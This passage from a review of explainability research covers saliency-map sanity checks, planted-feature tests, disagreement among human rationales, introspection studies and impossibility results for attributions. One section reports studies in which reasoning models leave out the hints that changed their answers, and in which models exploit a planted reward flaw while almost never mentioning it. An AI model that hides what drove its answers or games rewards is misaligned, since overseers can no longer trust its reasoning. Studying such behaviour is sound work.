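Madsen and colleagues instead fix the labels before training. To check that the labels make sense, they showed nine people the words most characteristic of 100 concepts. The people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round on 34 concepts, people rated the automatic labels at least as highly as labels other people had written.

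These results support the library more than the model, because the characteristic words came from passages that the labelling system had assigned to each concept, not from whatever activates the concept inside Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues report separately that the model's internal concepts match their labels better with more training, but they also describe how a mismatch could go unnoticed. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its contribution to each word would still be exactly right, and removing it would have the predicted effect, so no test of agreement could reveal the problem. To find it, someone would have to change the gender in a text about sports and see whether the "sports" concept changed too.

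## Does agreement with people show how the network decided?

A program that underlines words of praise without ever running a network would exactly match a person's marking of the example review. It would match whether the decision came from network A, which uses those words, or network B, which uses only the website's tag.

Agreement with people is evidence of how a network decided only if the explanation would have been different had the network decided differently. Suppose an auditor thinks a network is equally likely to be A or B. If a method known to be faithful returns {a, b}, the auditor can be sure the network is A, because the method would have returned {c} for B. If the underlining program returns {a, b}, the chance that the network is A is still one half. Both explanations agree perfectly with people, so the auditor can't use their scores to determine whether a method is faithful.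 To test that, researchers change the network and see whether the explanation changes, or build a network whose reasons they already know.

### Replacing the trained weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, looked for image explanation methods that behave like the underlining program. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the image. After each step, they made a new explanation map for the same picture and compared it with the original map. Inception v3, a large image classifier, took 17 steps. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that depends on that learning should look quite different.

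In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared the new network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It calculates the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at each unit, which gives a much cleaner picture. Its maps did not change, no matter how many layers were random. With shuffled labels, they changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

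The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input after several steps. The new maps still correlated with the originals if the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation fell to about zero almost at once if they included the signs. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the brightness of each pixel (given a black baseline). Take five pixels from a digit with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a random gradient of 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and 2.0. The products are 0, 0, 0.8, −0.5 and 0. Shading the pixels by the size of their scores shows the stroke of the digit, even though the gradient is random.

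A map like this can easily convince people, and so can the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues found this output strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those of guided backpropagation. The edges lie on the animal, where a viewer expects the reason to be. The experiment shows that a map's good appearance is unreliable evidence of how the network decided. It doesn't measure how plausible each method is, because the researchers didn't ask people to rate the maps.

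### How guided backpropagation copies the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already explained what produces the clean pictures in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a small network with random weights that compares each small patch y of the image with many filters. Each filter w is a list of random numbers. Its unit is active if w·y > 0, and it then affects the output through another random weight, v.

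Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are active and have a positive v. On average, each filter contributes

E[max(0, v)] × E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c²/2π) × y/‖y‖

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for an active filter and 0 otherwise, c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. Active filters all point partly towards y, and in every other direction they cancel out. What remains is a copy of the patch, and the overlapping copies roughly rebuild the image. The ordinary gradient also includes filters with a negative v. Since v averages zero, the copies cancel and leave only noise.

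The effect depends on the filters being small. In the experiments, 64 filters that each covered a small patch gave a clearer picture than 70,000 units that each covered the whole image.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation copies only part of the image, because the learned filters drop some patches, such as those without edges. But the copy still has little to do with the label. When Nie and colleagues asked for an explanation of a different label, the guided backpropagation map of a trained classifier barely changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. A map that fits "panda" and "busby" equally well may show what passed through the early layers, but it can't explain why the network chose one label over the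 other.

### What the critics of the test leave standing

Some methods may fail the randomisation test because of the pictures. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image. A trained network should use it, and a random network will respond to it as well, so the maps for the two networks can match even if both are right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided this by building tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair "espresso".

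Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its maps of a random network covered both photographs. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory, because filters that had learned to drop baboons would remove them from the copy. However, the evidence consists of example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye.

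Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the procedure itself. While only the later layers are random, the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the still-trained early layers and g is the random later ones. If φ ignores a feature, no g can make it matter, so a faithful explanation must score it near zero both before and after the later layers are randomized. Suppose the early layers of network A pass on the two words of praise and drop the tag. The tag's score should then stay at zero however random the later layers are. In their photographs, a lake and some grass stayed unimportant in this way. A faithful method will therefore look somewhat insensitive to randomization until the early layers are random too.

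The scoring also rewards noise. One common measure of the similarity between two maps, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero, which brings the factor close to zero, and in this test low similarity counts as success. A method that printed random dots would get an excellent score. The gradient's maps are noisy, so it may owe some of its success to this. When Binder and colleagues blurred patches of the image instead and watched the output, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients.

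None of these critics dispute that an explanation of a network has to depend on the network. If a map stays the same when every layer is random, on a task where the right map is known to change, it doesn't describe what the network learned. The test can reject such a method, but it can't rank the methods that pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods which leave the gradient calculation unmodified are sensitive to the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that an image classifier's maps changed greatly when its weights were random, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but random dots would also have passed the test.

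### Planting the reason in advance

An explanation can change with the network and still be wrong. To check whether it is right, researchers modify the training data so that they know which feature the network must use. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues reassigned the labels of photographs so that the original content no longer predicted them, then altered the pictures in a way that did, for instance with a watermark. A network that labels new pictures accurately must be using the alteration. They found failures in attributions for images, in attention weights and in networks trained to select rationales. Human markings would not reveal these failures, because someone asked to mark the reason for a bird's label will mark the bird.

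In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a planted signal to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for a signal such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes made a network appear to rely on the signal when it did not. The snow in the LIME study was an easier case because a student can see it and name it.

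In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted special words in texts. Some popular versions of attribution methods ranked the planted words badly even when a single word revealed the label. The researchers recommend repeating the test for each new combination of network and task.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited language models that choose among fixed answers without writing any text. The audit used both planted reasons and human highlights. Some inputs were routine medical notes with a rule such as "classify the case as immediate if the note contains the code word 'saffron'". For these notes, Delaunay explained only decisions in which the model had followed the rule, so the code words were known to be the reason. Other inputs were sentence pairs from e-SNLI, which records the words that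 people highlighted.

The table shows the fraction of top-ranked words that were right. Leave-one-out scores each word by how much the output falls when only that word is removed.

| Method | Human highlights | Rule: either of two code words | Rule: any of three code words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.575 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Shapley values | 0.565 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 |
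| Random | 0.216 | – | – |

The method that agreed best with people missed about a third of the planted words. When one code word was enough and only one was present, every method found it at least 95% of the time. Problems arise when a rule accepts either of two words and both are present. As in network A, deleting one word then hardly changes the output, so leave-one-out gives neither much credit. Shapley values avoid this problem in both cases.

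The differences in the first column are small and come from one small model, while the rule results combine six models and use different texts. But leave-one-out also did worse than the other methods in the table when Delaunay ran deletion tests on a set of inputs that included the highlighted pairs, so choosing a method by its agreement with people would have been a mistake on either test.

All three methods agreed with people far more than random scores did. The methods work by running the model on altered texts, so they could hardly have matched people's highlights this well unless the model used many of the same words. The agreement is therefore evidence about the model, but only because the methods are known to depend on it.

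An unfaithful explanation can also look unconvincing. One of Delaunay's notes describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care. No single deletion lowered this by as much as one percentage point, so leave-one-out ranked "glasses" and "insistence" among the five most important words. Shapley values put "slurred", "sudden" and "droop" in the top five. A doctor who preferred the Shapley explanation because it made medical sense would probably also have picked the more faithful one.

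None of these networks was built to mislead, but someone can alter a network so that its explanations look acceptable while its decisions stay the same.

### Measuring both properties in one study

Plausibility and faithfulness favored different methods in DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews. Attention weights matched human markings better than LIME did, but LIME had the better comprehensiveness score, which measures faithfulness.

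Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, kept the explanation methods the same and changed the networks. They removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Removing layers is a common way to make models more efficient, and removing eight usually reduced accuracy only slightly. After each removal, they explained the models' answers with LIME and SHAP and measured the explanations' comprehensiveness and sufficiency on 200 texts from each of eight datasets. They also compared the explanations with words that four people had marked.

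Agreement with people stayed broadly stable as the layers were removed, but the deletion scores often changed a lot. Removing eight layers lowered Llama-2's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but it lowered the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.282 to 0.112. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that explanations can remain plausible while becoming less faithful.

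That may be true, but the evidence has several weaknesses. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls when the top words are deleted, so it shrinks when a model becomes less confident. If deleting those words halves the probability, a model that starts at 0.9 scores 0.45 and one that starts at 0.6 scores 0.3, even though the words matter equally in proportion. Agreement depends only on how the words rank, so a loss of confidence needn't affect it. Tropeano and colleagues accept that falling confidence may explain part of the result.

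The two deletion scores also don't always get worse. Sufficiency often fell, which is an improvement, and removing eight layers from Mistral improved both scores on a set of tweets. Some changes are too erratic to trust. Removing one layer from Llama-3 cut comprehensiveness on the yes-or-no questions from 0.384 to 0.088, but with four removed it was 0.342, and accuracy stayed at about 82% throughout. It seems more likely that the model's response to shortened prompts changed briefly than that the basis for its answers changed and then changed back.

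The human annotations are even more limited. Four people each marked eight texts per dataset, but three of the eight were the same for everyone, so they covered only 23 different texts per dataset. Agreement among the annotators on the shared texts was mostly poor. With so few marked texts, moderate changes in plausibility could have gone unnoticed.

Faithfulness scores can change while performance stays the same. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes in a network that classifies human rights cases. Performance was unchanged, but the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations got worse in all five training runs. A penalty made from randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the attempt to remove stereotypes was not the cause. They didn't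 compare the explanations with human markings.

### Written reasons and planted hints

Written reasons are the explanations most like those a person would give, and fluent ones are easy to believe. Researchers test them by asking a language model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with an added hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

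Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one set-up, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). Biases like this one lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 tasks. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias.

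Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt asked them to. Newer reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before they answer, and they more often acknowledge what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans added cues such as a professor's opinion about the answer. When the cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

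Researchers at Anthropic found lower rates with a wider range of hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The difference between 59% and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the rate depends on the choice of hints. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

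The Anthropic researchers also trained models in artificial settings where a planted flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it in less than 2% of their written reasoning.

A failed hint test shows that the written reasons are incomplete, but not that they are all false. The model may have weighed the stated reasons as well as the hint. So step-by-step reasoning can improve predictions of a model's answers, as Hong and Roth found, and still leave out an influence that decided a particular answer. A model that mentions the hint has passed the test only for that hint, and may have left out other influences that the testers didn't plant.

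A model's own account of its decision isn't always more plausible than an attribution, either. Delaunay asked Qwen3.5-4B to name the words behind its decisions on invented emergency cases. About 45% of the words it named came from the passages with the relevant clinical signs, compared with 57% of the top words in its attributions when it answered without giving reasons.

Written reasons are more reliable when the model needs to write them out to reach its answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to work something out before a hint helped. The models then almost always showed that work in their reasoning. A simple hint can influence the answer without being mentioned, but a long calculation is difficult to do without writing it down.

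## Is a human explanation a sound standard?

Researchers who score explanations by their agreement with people treat the human explanation as the right answer. This seems harmless for the example review, where nearly anyone would mark the two words of praise. Real texts are less clear, and careful people often mark different words in them.

### How far people agree with each other

Counting matches exaggerates agreement. Suppose a review has ten words. One person marks the first and second words, and another marks the first and third. They treat eight of the ten words alike, but seven of those eight are words that neither of them marked. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that chance alone would produce:

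α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of words on which the two people disagree, and D_e is the share expected if their decisions were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. In the example, D_o = 0.2. The two people made 20 decisions, 4 to mark a word and 16 to leave it unmarked, so D_e, the probability that two decisions drawn at random differ, is 2 × 4 × 16 / (20 × 19), or about 0.337. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.337 ≈ 0.41, although the two people agree on 80% of the words.

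In *Learning to Explain: Supervised Token Attribution from Transformer Attention Patterns*, Mihaila (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for rationales about the sentiment of film reviews, 0.64 for grammatical errors and 0.46 for hate speech. This order makes sense because a word like "excellent" is an obvious sign of a favourable review, while people can reasonably differ about what makes a post hateful.

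The figures themselves are less solid. According to the paper's appendix, two people verified rationales that a language model had produced for film reviews and grammar, on 195 and 51 examples respectively. People who check the same draft will probably agree more than people who start from an unmarked text. The hate speech figure comes from Mathew and colleagues, who report it alongside the labelling of their posts and compare it with datasets that have no rationales, so it seems to measure agreement about labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports agreement of 0.42 on labels and 0.49 on rationales for the same dataset, HateXplain. So people agree only moderately about hate speech, whichever figure is used.

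Disagreement between people limits what a network's score can mean. According to *Disagreeing Rationales*, the average overlap (IOU) between two people's rationales is 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians. DeYoung and colleagues' IOU F1 counts a match only above 0.5, so many of the HateXplain rationales would not count as matches if another person's rationale were the standard.

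### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers usually settle such differences by majority vote, which can discard a reason along with the label it supported. In one example from *Disagreeing Rationales*, two people called a post about immigration hateful and a third called it merely offensive. Only the third marked the word "idiot". That word may well be why they saw the post as an insult rather than an attack on a group, but the majority rationale leaves it out.

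The study tests the effects of keeping such differences in training and scoring. It trains BERT networks on several versions of the human markings: the words that most people marked, the words that anyone marked, randomly sampled words, or a graded score for each word based on how many people marked it. Some networks learn first to predict hidden parts of the markings and then to label posts. Others learn the labels and the markings together. The explanations are the networks' attention weights. IOU F1 and token F1 compare these weights with the words that most people marked, while AUPRC uses graded scores. The table shows five of the ten networks trained on HateXplain.

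| Training | Human markings used | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Marked by most people | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| Two stages | Marked by anyone | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| Joint | Marked by most people | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| Joint | Randomly sampled words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| Joint | Graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

Of the first two networks, the one trained on anyone's words agrees with people far better than the other by IOU F1 but far worse by AUPRC. Across all ten networks, the correlation between the two measures is 0.01. Disagreement among people can't be the only cause of this mismatch, because unlike IOU F1, AUPRC also doesn't need a cut-off for the network's attention weights.

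The network trained on randomly sampled words has the highest IOU F1 in the table, which casts doubt on the measure. On the Portuguese comments, the same training scored only 0.373, compared with 0.716 for training on the majority's words. Each network was trained with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

*Disagreeing Rationales* recommends choosing a measure to suit the task and checking the choice with experts in the subject. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide whose markings to use as the standard. Five people from different backgrounds rated the plausibility of one network's explanation on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

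### Whether people know their own reasons

Even if everyone marked the same words, those words might not be what led them to the label. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested how well people can report what influenced them. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

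Another of their experiments closely resembles a deletion test. They gave 152 students a scene from a novel and asked about its emotional impact. Some students read a version without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage changed the average rating by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. A network's rationale with so little effect on the output would have a comprehensiveness score of about zero.

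Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect that the others reported. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often can't directly observe what caused a judgement, so they name a plausible cause. Whether their reports are right then depends on whether the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The same is true of explanations from the program that underlines words of praise without running a network.

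These experiments show that such errors happen, but not how common they are, because Nisbett and Wilson chose the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. They also suggest that shoppers in the stockings experiment may look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen more. If so, position mattered only indirectly, through the order of inspection, and people who denied that position influenced them were not entirely mistaken.

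*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, someone might accurately describe how they compared the stockings without knowing what influenced the comparison, so the experiment would not show that introspection is untrustworthy. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help much with rationales if researchers treat the marked words as the causes of the person's judgement.

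*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that people can accurately report how they made a choice. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for a home. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes expected 0.44 on average.

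Participants might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accuracy. These observers did worse, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants seem to have known something their choices alone did not reveal. But the participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and only 35% to 47% of them correctly reported the whole method they had used to combine the attributes.

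People who mark rationales are in a similar position in one respect, since the words are in front of them just as the attributes were. However, the words in a sentence affect each other's meaning, and many annotators, such as the e-SNLI workers, are justifying a label they were given. Mathew and colleagues tried to have the same people label and highlight each hateful or offensive post, but this was not always possible. Such highlights show what a person thinks would justify the label, which may differ from what led anyone to choose it.

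### What human explanations convey

Human explanations also differ in the information they contain. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) distinguishes three kinds. For example, a claim might be that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the text might name the album and then say when "it" was released.

- Evidence is the relevant part of the text, here the two sentences.
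- A proximal mechanism says how the evidence leads to the label: "it" refers to the album, and the date says when the release happened.
- A procedure is a rule that someone could apply directly. For a different task, deciding whether two people are married, one such rule is to look for the words "and his wife" between their names.

Rationales are evidence, and Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain a label because it leaves out how the label follows from it. For example, a network that computes ab needs both words of praise, while network A needs only one. If a person marks {a, b}, the marking fits both rules equally well, so it doesn't show which one the person had in mind.

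The words people mark also depend on the question they are asked. Tan compares two studies of sentiment. One asked people for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, and the other asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. For the example review, people might mark {a} in answer to the first question and {a, b} in answer to the second. The F1 score of a network's explanation could then rise or fall by 1/3 even if neither the network nor people's opinion of the review changed.

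Some labels have no suitable evidence to mark. Tan gives the example of a comment labelled as containing no personal attack, where the reason for the label is the absence of an attack. Similarly, a sentence that is ungrammatical because it lacks a verb has no faulty word to highlight. On Mihaila's grammar dataset, randomly chosen words matched the human standard better (F1 of 0.387) than any of the twelve established explanation methods (0.356 at best). Missing words may partly explain this result, as may the scoring, which made every established method mark up to 15 words in each sentence.

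Written explanations can include the mechanism, but people seldom spell it out. One worker explained why "Men are attending a festival" follows from a longer sentence by writing that the men are attending the festival. Tan doesn't treat this as carelessness, because everyday explanations always leave out steps and people who can give the right label can't always explain it. Most drivers, for example, can predict that turning the key will start the car but can't say in detail why.

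Tan's last distinction is about where the label comes from. In an emulation task, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, people decide the right answer and a network learns to imitate them. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a medical treatment will work, the answer comes from the world, and a network may find patterns that people have missed. A human explanation is a doubtful standard for a discovery task because the people who wrote it may not know what determines the answer.

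### Accurate networks that use other parts of the picture

More accurate networks can differ from people even in recognising objects in photographs, which looks like an emulation task. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with maps from ClickMe, an online game that covered 196,499 ImageNet pictures. A player selects the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object, and a network tries to identify the object from those parts alone. The map for each photograph records how often players selected each pixel.

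Fel and colleagues used the gradient to make a map for each network and measured its rank correlation with the human map. They then divided that correlation by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means a network's map matches the human map as closely as the maps from two halves of the players match on average.

DenseNet121 had the highest agreement with people, at 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt labelled 85.8% of the pictures correctly, the most of any network, but its agreement was 22%, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. A single fixed map, the average of all the human maps, agreed with people better than about half of the networks did.

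ClickMe players may have learned to select whatever helped their network partner, but this can't explain the whole trend. Fel and colleagues found the same trend with maps from a version of the game in which both players were people. They also found it in an experiment that gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. In that experiment, the more accurate networks were less like people in how quickly their answers improved as more of the important parts became visible.

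The trend has several possible causes, and a falling score doesn't show which are responsible. The newer networks may use good evidence that people overlook, or they may rely on coincidences in the dataset, such as a background that usually accompanies one kind of object. Fel and colleagues consider the second explanation at least as likely as the first. The gradient maps could also be at fault. As network A showed, a gradient can be zero for the features that produced an output, and this problem may be worse for some network designs than for others.

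Greater accuracy doesn't require lower agreement, however. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with what they call a neural harmonizer, which minimises

L_label + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(gᵢ)⁺ − z(hᵢ)⁺‖ + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

L_label penalises wrong labels, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. In the middle term, gᵢ is the network's gradient map and hᵢ the human map, both reduced to resolution i. The function z rescales a map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0. The penalty therefore compares only the above-average parts of each map, from fine detail to broad regions.

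This training raised the agreement of a vision transformer (an image network built around attention) from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy by 4%. Two of the other networks also improved on both, while the fourth gained agreement but little accuracy.

The higher agreement is partly a result of the training, which adjusted the gradient maps directly. The half-second experiment is a better test of whether the networks decide differently. In it, the harmonized networks used the visible parts of the pictures more like people did, although nobody had trained them for that task. But the visible parts were the ones people consider important, so networks trained to rely on such parts had an advantage.

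In a later doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports another way to produce human-like maps, by restricting a network to 1-Lipschitz functions, whose output can never change by more than the input does. Fel finds a link between this kind of stability and explanations that align with human reasoning. Agreement between a network's explanations and people's may therefore depend on how smoothly the network responds to its input, as well as on whether it has learned people's reasons.

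### When the network gets the label wrong

Suppose we remove the tag from the example review. Network B now outputs 0, classifying the review as negative, while a person still classifies it as positive and marks {a, b}. An explanation method that returned {a, b} for B's decision would match the person's explanation, but two words of praise can't be why B classified the review as negative. B did so because the tag is missing, and no marking of the remaining words could show this.

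The HateXplain paper, by Mathew and colleagues, includes a milder case, a post that people labelled hateful and BERT labelled offensive. LIME's explanation of BERT's decision includes several of the words that people marked. The overlap shows that BERT responded to many of the right words, but it doesn't explain why those words led to the milder label, which is what anyone investigating the error needs to know.

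Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving errors out. Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to turn BERT's attention weights into human-like rationales, and trained and tested it only on texts that BERT had labelled correctly. Mihaila argues that attention may be unreliable when the model is wrong. The networks in *Disagreeing Rationales* labelled only 66% to 70% of the HateXplain posts correctly, so the same filter would exclude 30% to 34% of their decisions, which are the ones a developer most needs to understand. Someone using ExpNet on new texts also wouldn't know which decisions to leave out.

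Researchers could instead ask people to explain the label the network gave. People would usually be able to offer an explanation since, as Tan points out, they can produce explanations for incorrect labels too. But someone asked why a glowing review is negative can only guess, and the guess would be no better a standard than the original marking.

### Checking whether the reasons are acceptable

Defenders of human rationales can reply that these objections concern a misuse of them. A human rationale may show which reasons people would accept even if it is a poor record of how a network decided. An auditor could find the network's reasons with a method known to be faithful, then compare them with the human ones. Network B's reasons, {c}, do not overlap with the human reasons, {a, b}, so the auditor should conclude that the network is at fault, not the explanation.

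This reply answers the objection from Nisbett and Wilson almost completely. The shoppers were probably wrong to deny that position influenced them, but they were right that position is no reason to think one pair of stockings better than an identical pair. An auditor only needs people to judge what counts as a good reason, so it doesn't matter whether they know what caused their own decisions.

Disagreement is also less of a problem when people are asked which reasons to rule out. They may differ over whether a rationale should include one or both words of praise, but nearly all would reject the website's tag. This favours asking people to mark what is irrelevant, as Ross and colleagues did. That approach helps less with hate speech, where people disagree about what the label means, so an auditor has to adopt a particular group's standard and should say which one.

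The reply is weakest for discovery tasks. A network that predicts whether a treatment will work might rely on a real biological sign that doctors haven't noticed, and it would then score worse when its explanations are compared with theirs. Low agreement is then a reason to investigate the sign before rejecting the network, for instance by checking whether it still predicts the outcome in another hospital.

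Even when a network's explanation closely matches a human's, the network can use an acceptable word in an unacceptable way. Fel and colleagues similarly distinguish between where the important features of a picture are and how an observer uses them. A hate speech classifier might rely on the name of a religious group in a post that attacks the group, and people would mark that name as important too. But it might also flag every friendly mention of the group. To find out, an auditor would have to keep the name, change the words around it and see whether the label changes.

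## How much can the explanation of one decision say about the network?

Even a correct explanation may not show what the network would do if the words changed. A third network, C, computes (a + b)/2. On the full review, A and C both output 1, and integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the two networks the same attribution, (½, ½, 0). But deleting "brilliant" lowers C's output to ½ and leaves A's at 1.

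A network that computes ab, and so needs both words of praise, completes the picture. Call it D.

| Network | Output on the full review | Attribution | Output without "brilliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a + b − ab | 1 | (½, ½, 0) | 1 |
| C: (a + b)/2 | 1 | (½, ½, 0) | ½ |
| D: ab | 1 | (½, ½, 0) | 0 |

The same attribution fits every value in between. Mix A and D in the proportions t and 1 − t:

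t(a + b − ab) + (1 − t)ab

Every such mixture outputs 1 on the full review and has the attribution (½, ½, 0), but without "brilliant" it outputs t. (Network C is the mixture with t = ½.) So the attribution doesn't narrow down the answer at all, although none of its scores is wrong.

Faithfulness tests don't help much here. The rationale {a, b} gets perfect sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for all three networks. Infidelity with random deletions is 0 for C and ⅛ for both A and D, so it distinguishes C from the other two but doesn't distinguish A from D, the two that differ most.

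### Why some attributions can do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem applies generally to methods with two properties that integrated gradients and SHAP share.

Completeness, in their version, allows for a whole distribution of baselines X′:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

With a single baseline, the average is simply the baseline's output. Linearity means that adding two functions together adds their attributions. If a network computes f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with a separate function for each feature, then integrated gradients and SHAP score each feature by its own function alone:

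φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(X′ᵢ)]

This compares the function's value at the input with its average value at the baseline, and ignores everything else about its shape.

For example, suppose a lender's network works this way, and one of its features is the applicant's savings in thousands of dollars. The savings function is 0.2 at the baseline of 0 and 0.6 at this applicant's 2, so savings get a score of 0.4. In one network the function goes on rising, to 0.8 at 3. In another it peaks at 2 and falls to 0.4 at 3. Saving more would help the applicant in the first case and hurt in the second, but the attribution is the same. (If the baseline is an average over many applicants, the second network also has to score some of them higher, to keep the average unchanged.)

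The theorems therefore need two assumptions. First, the networks considered must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, since units that replace negative values with zero can join straight pieces into almost any shape. Second, the baseline must include inputs outside the region the question is about.

To see why this amounts to guessing, imagine someone who reads the attribution and then answers yes or no to the question "Would more savings raise the score?" Let sensitivity be the chance of a correct yes, for whichever network makes that chance lowest, and specificity the chance of a correct no, defined in the same way. The two lending networks have identical attributions, so the reader says yes with the same probability p for both. Sensitivity can't exceed p, specificity can't exceed 1 − p, and so

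sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and says yes with probability p scores exactly 1.

The result applies to several uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision, as in the savings example. Another is checking whether a network uses a feature it shouldn't. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of "brilliant" and the website's tag is present. On the full review it outputs 0, and integrated gradients and Shapley values are both (0, 0, 0). An auditor might conclude that the tag has no effect, but deleting it changes the output to 1.

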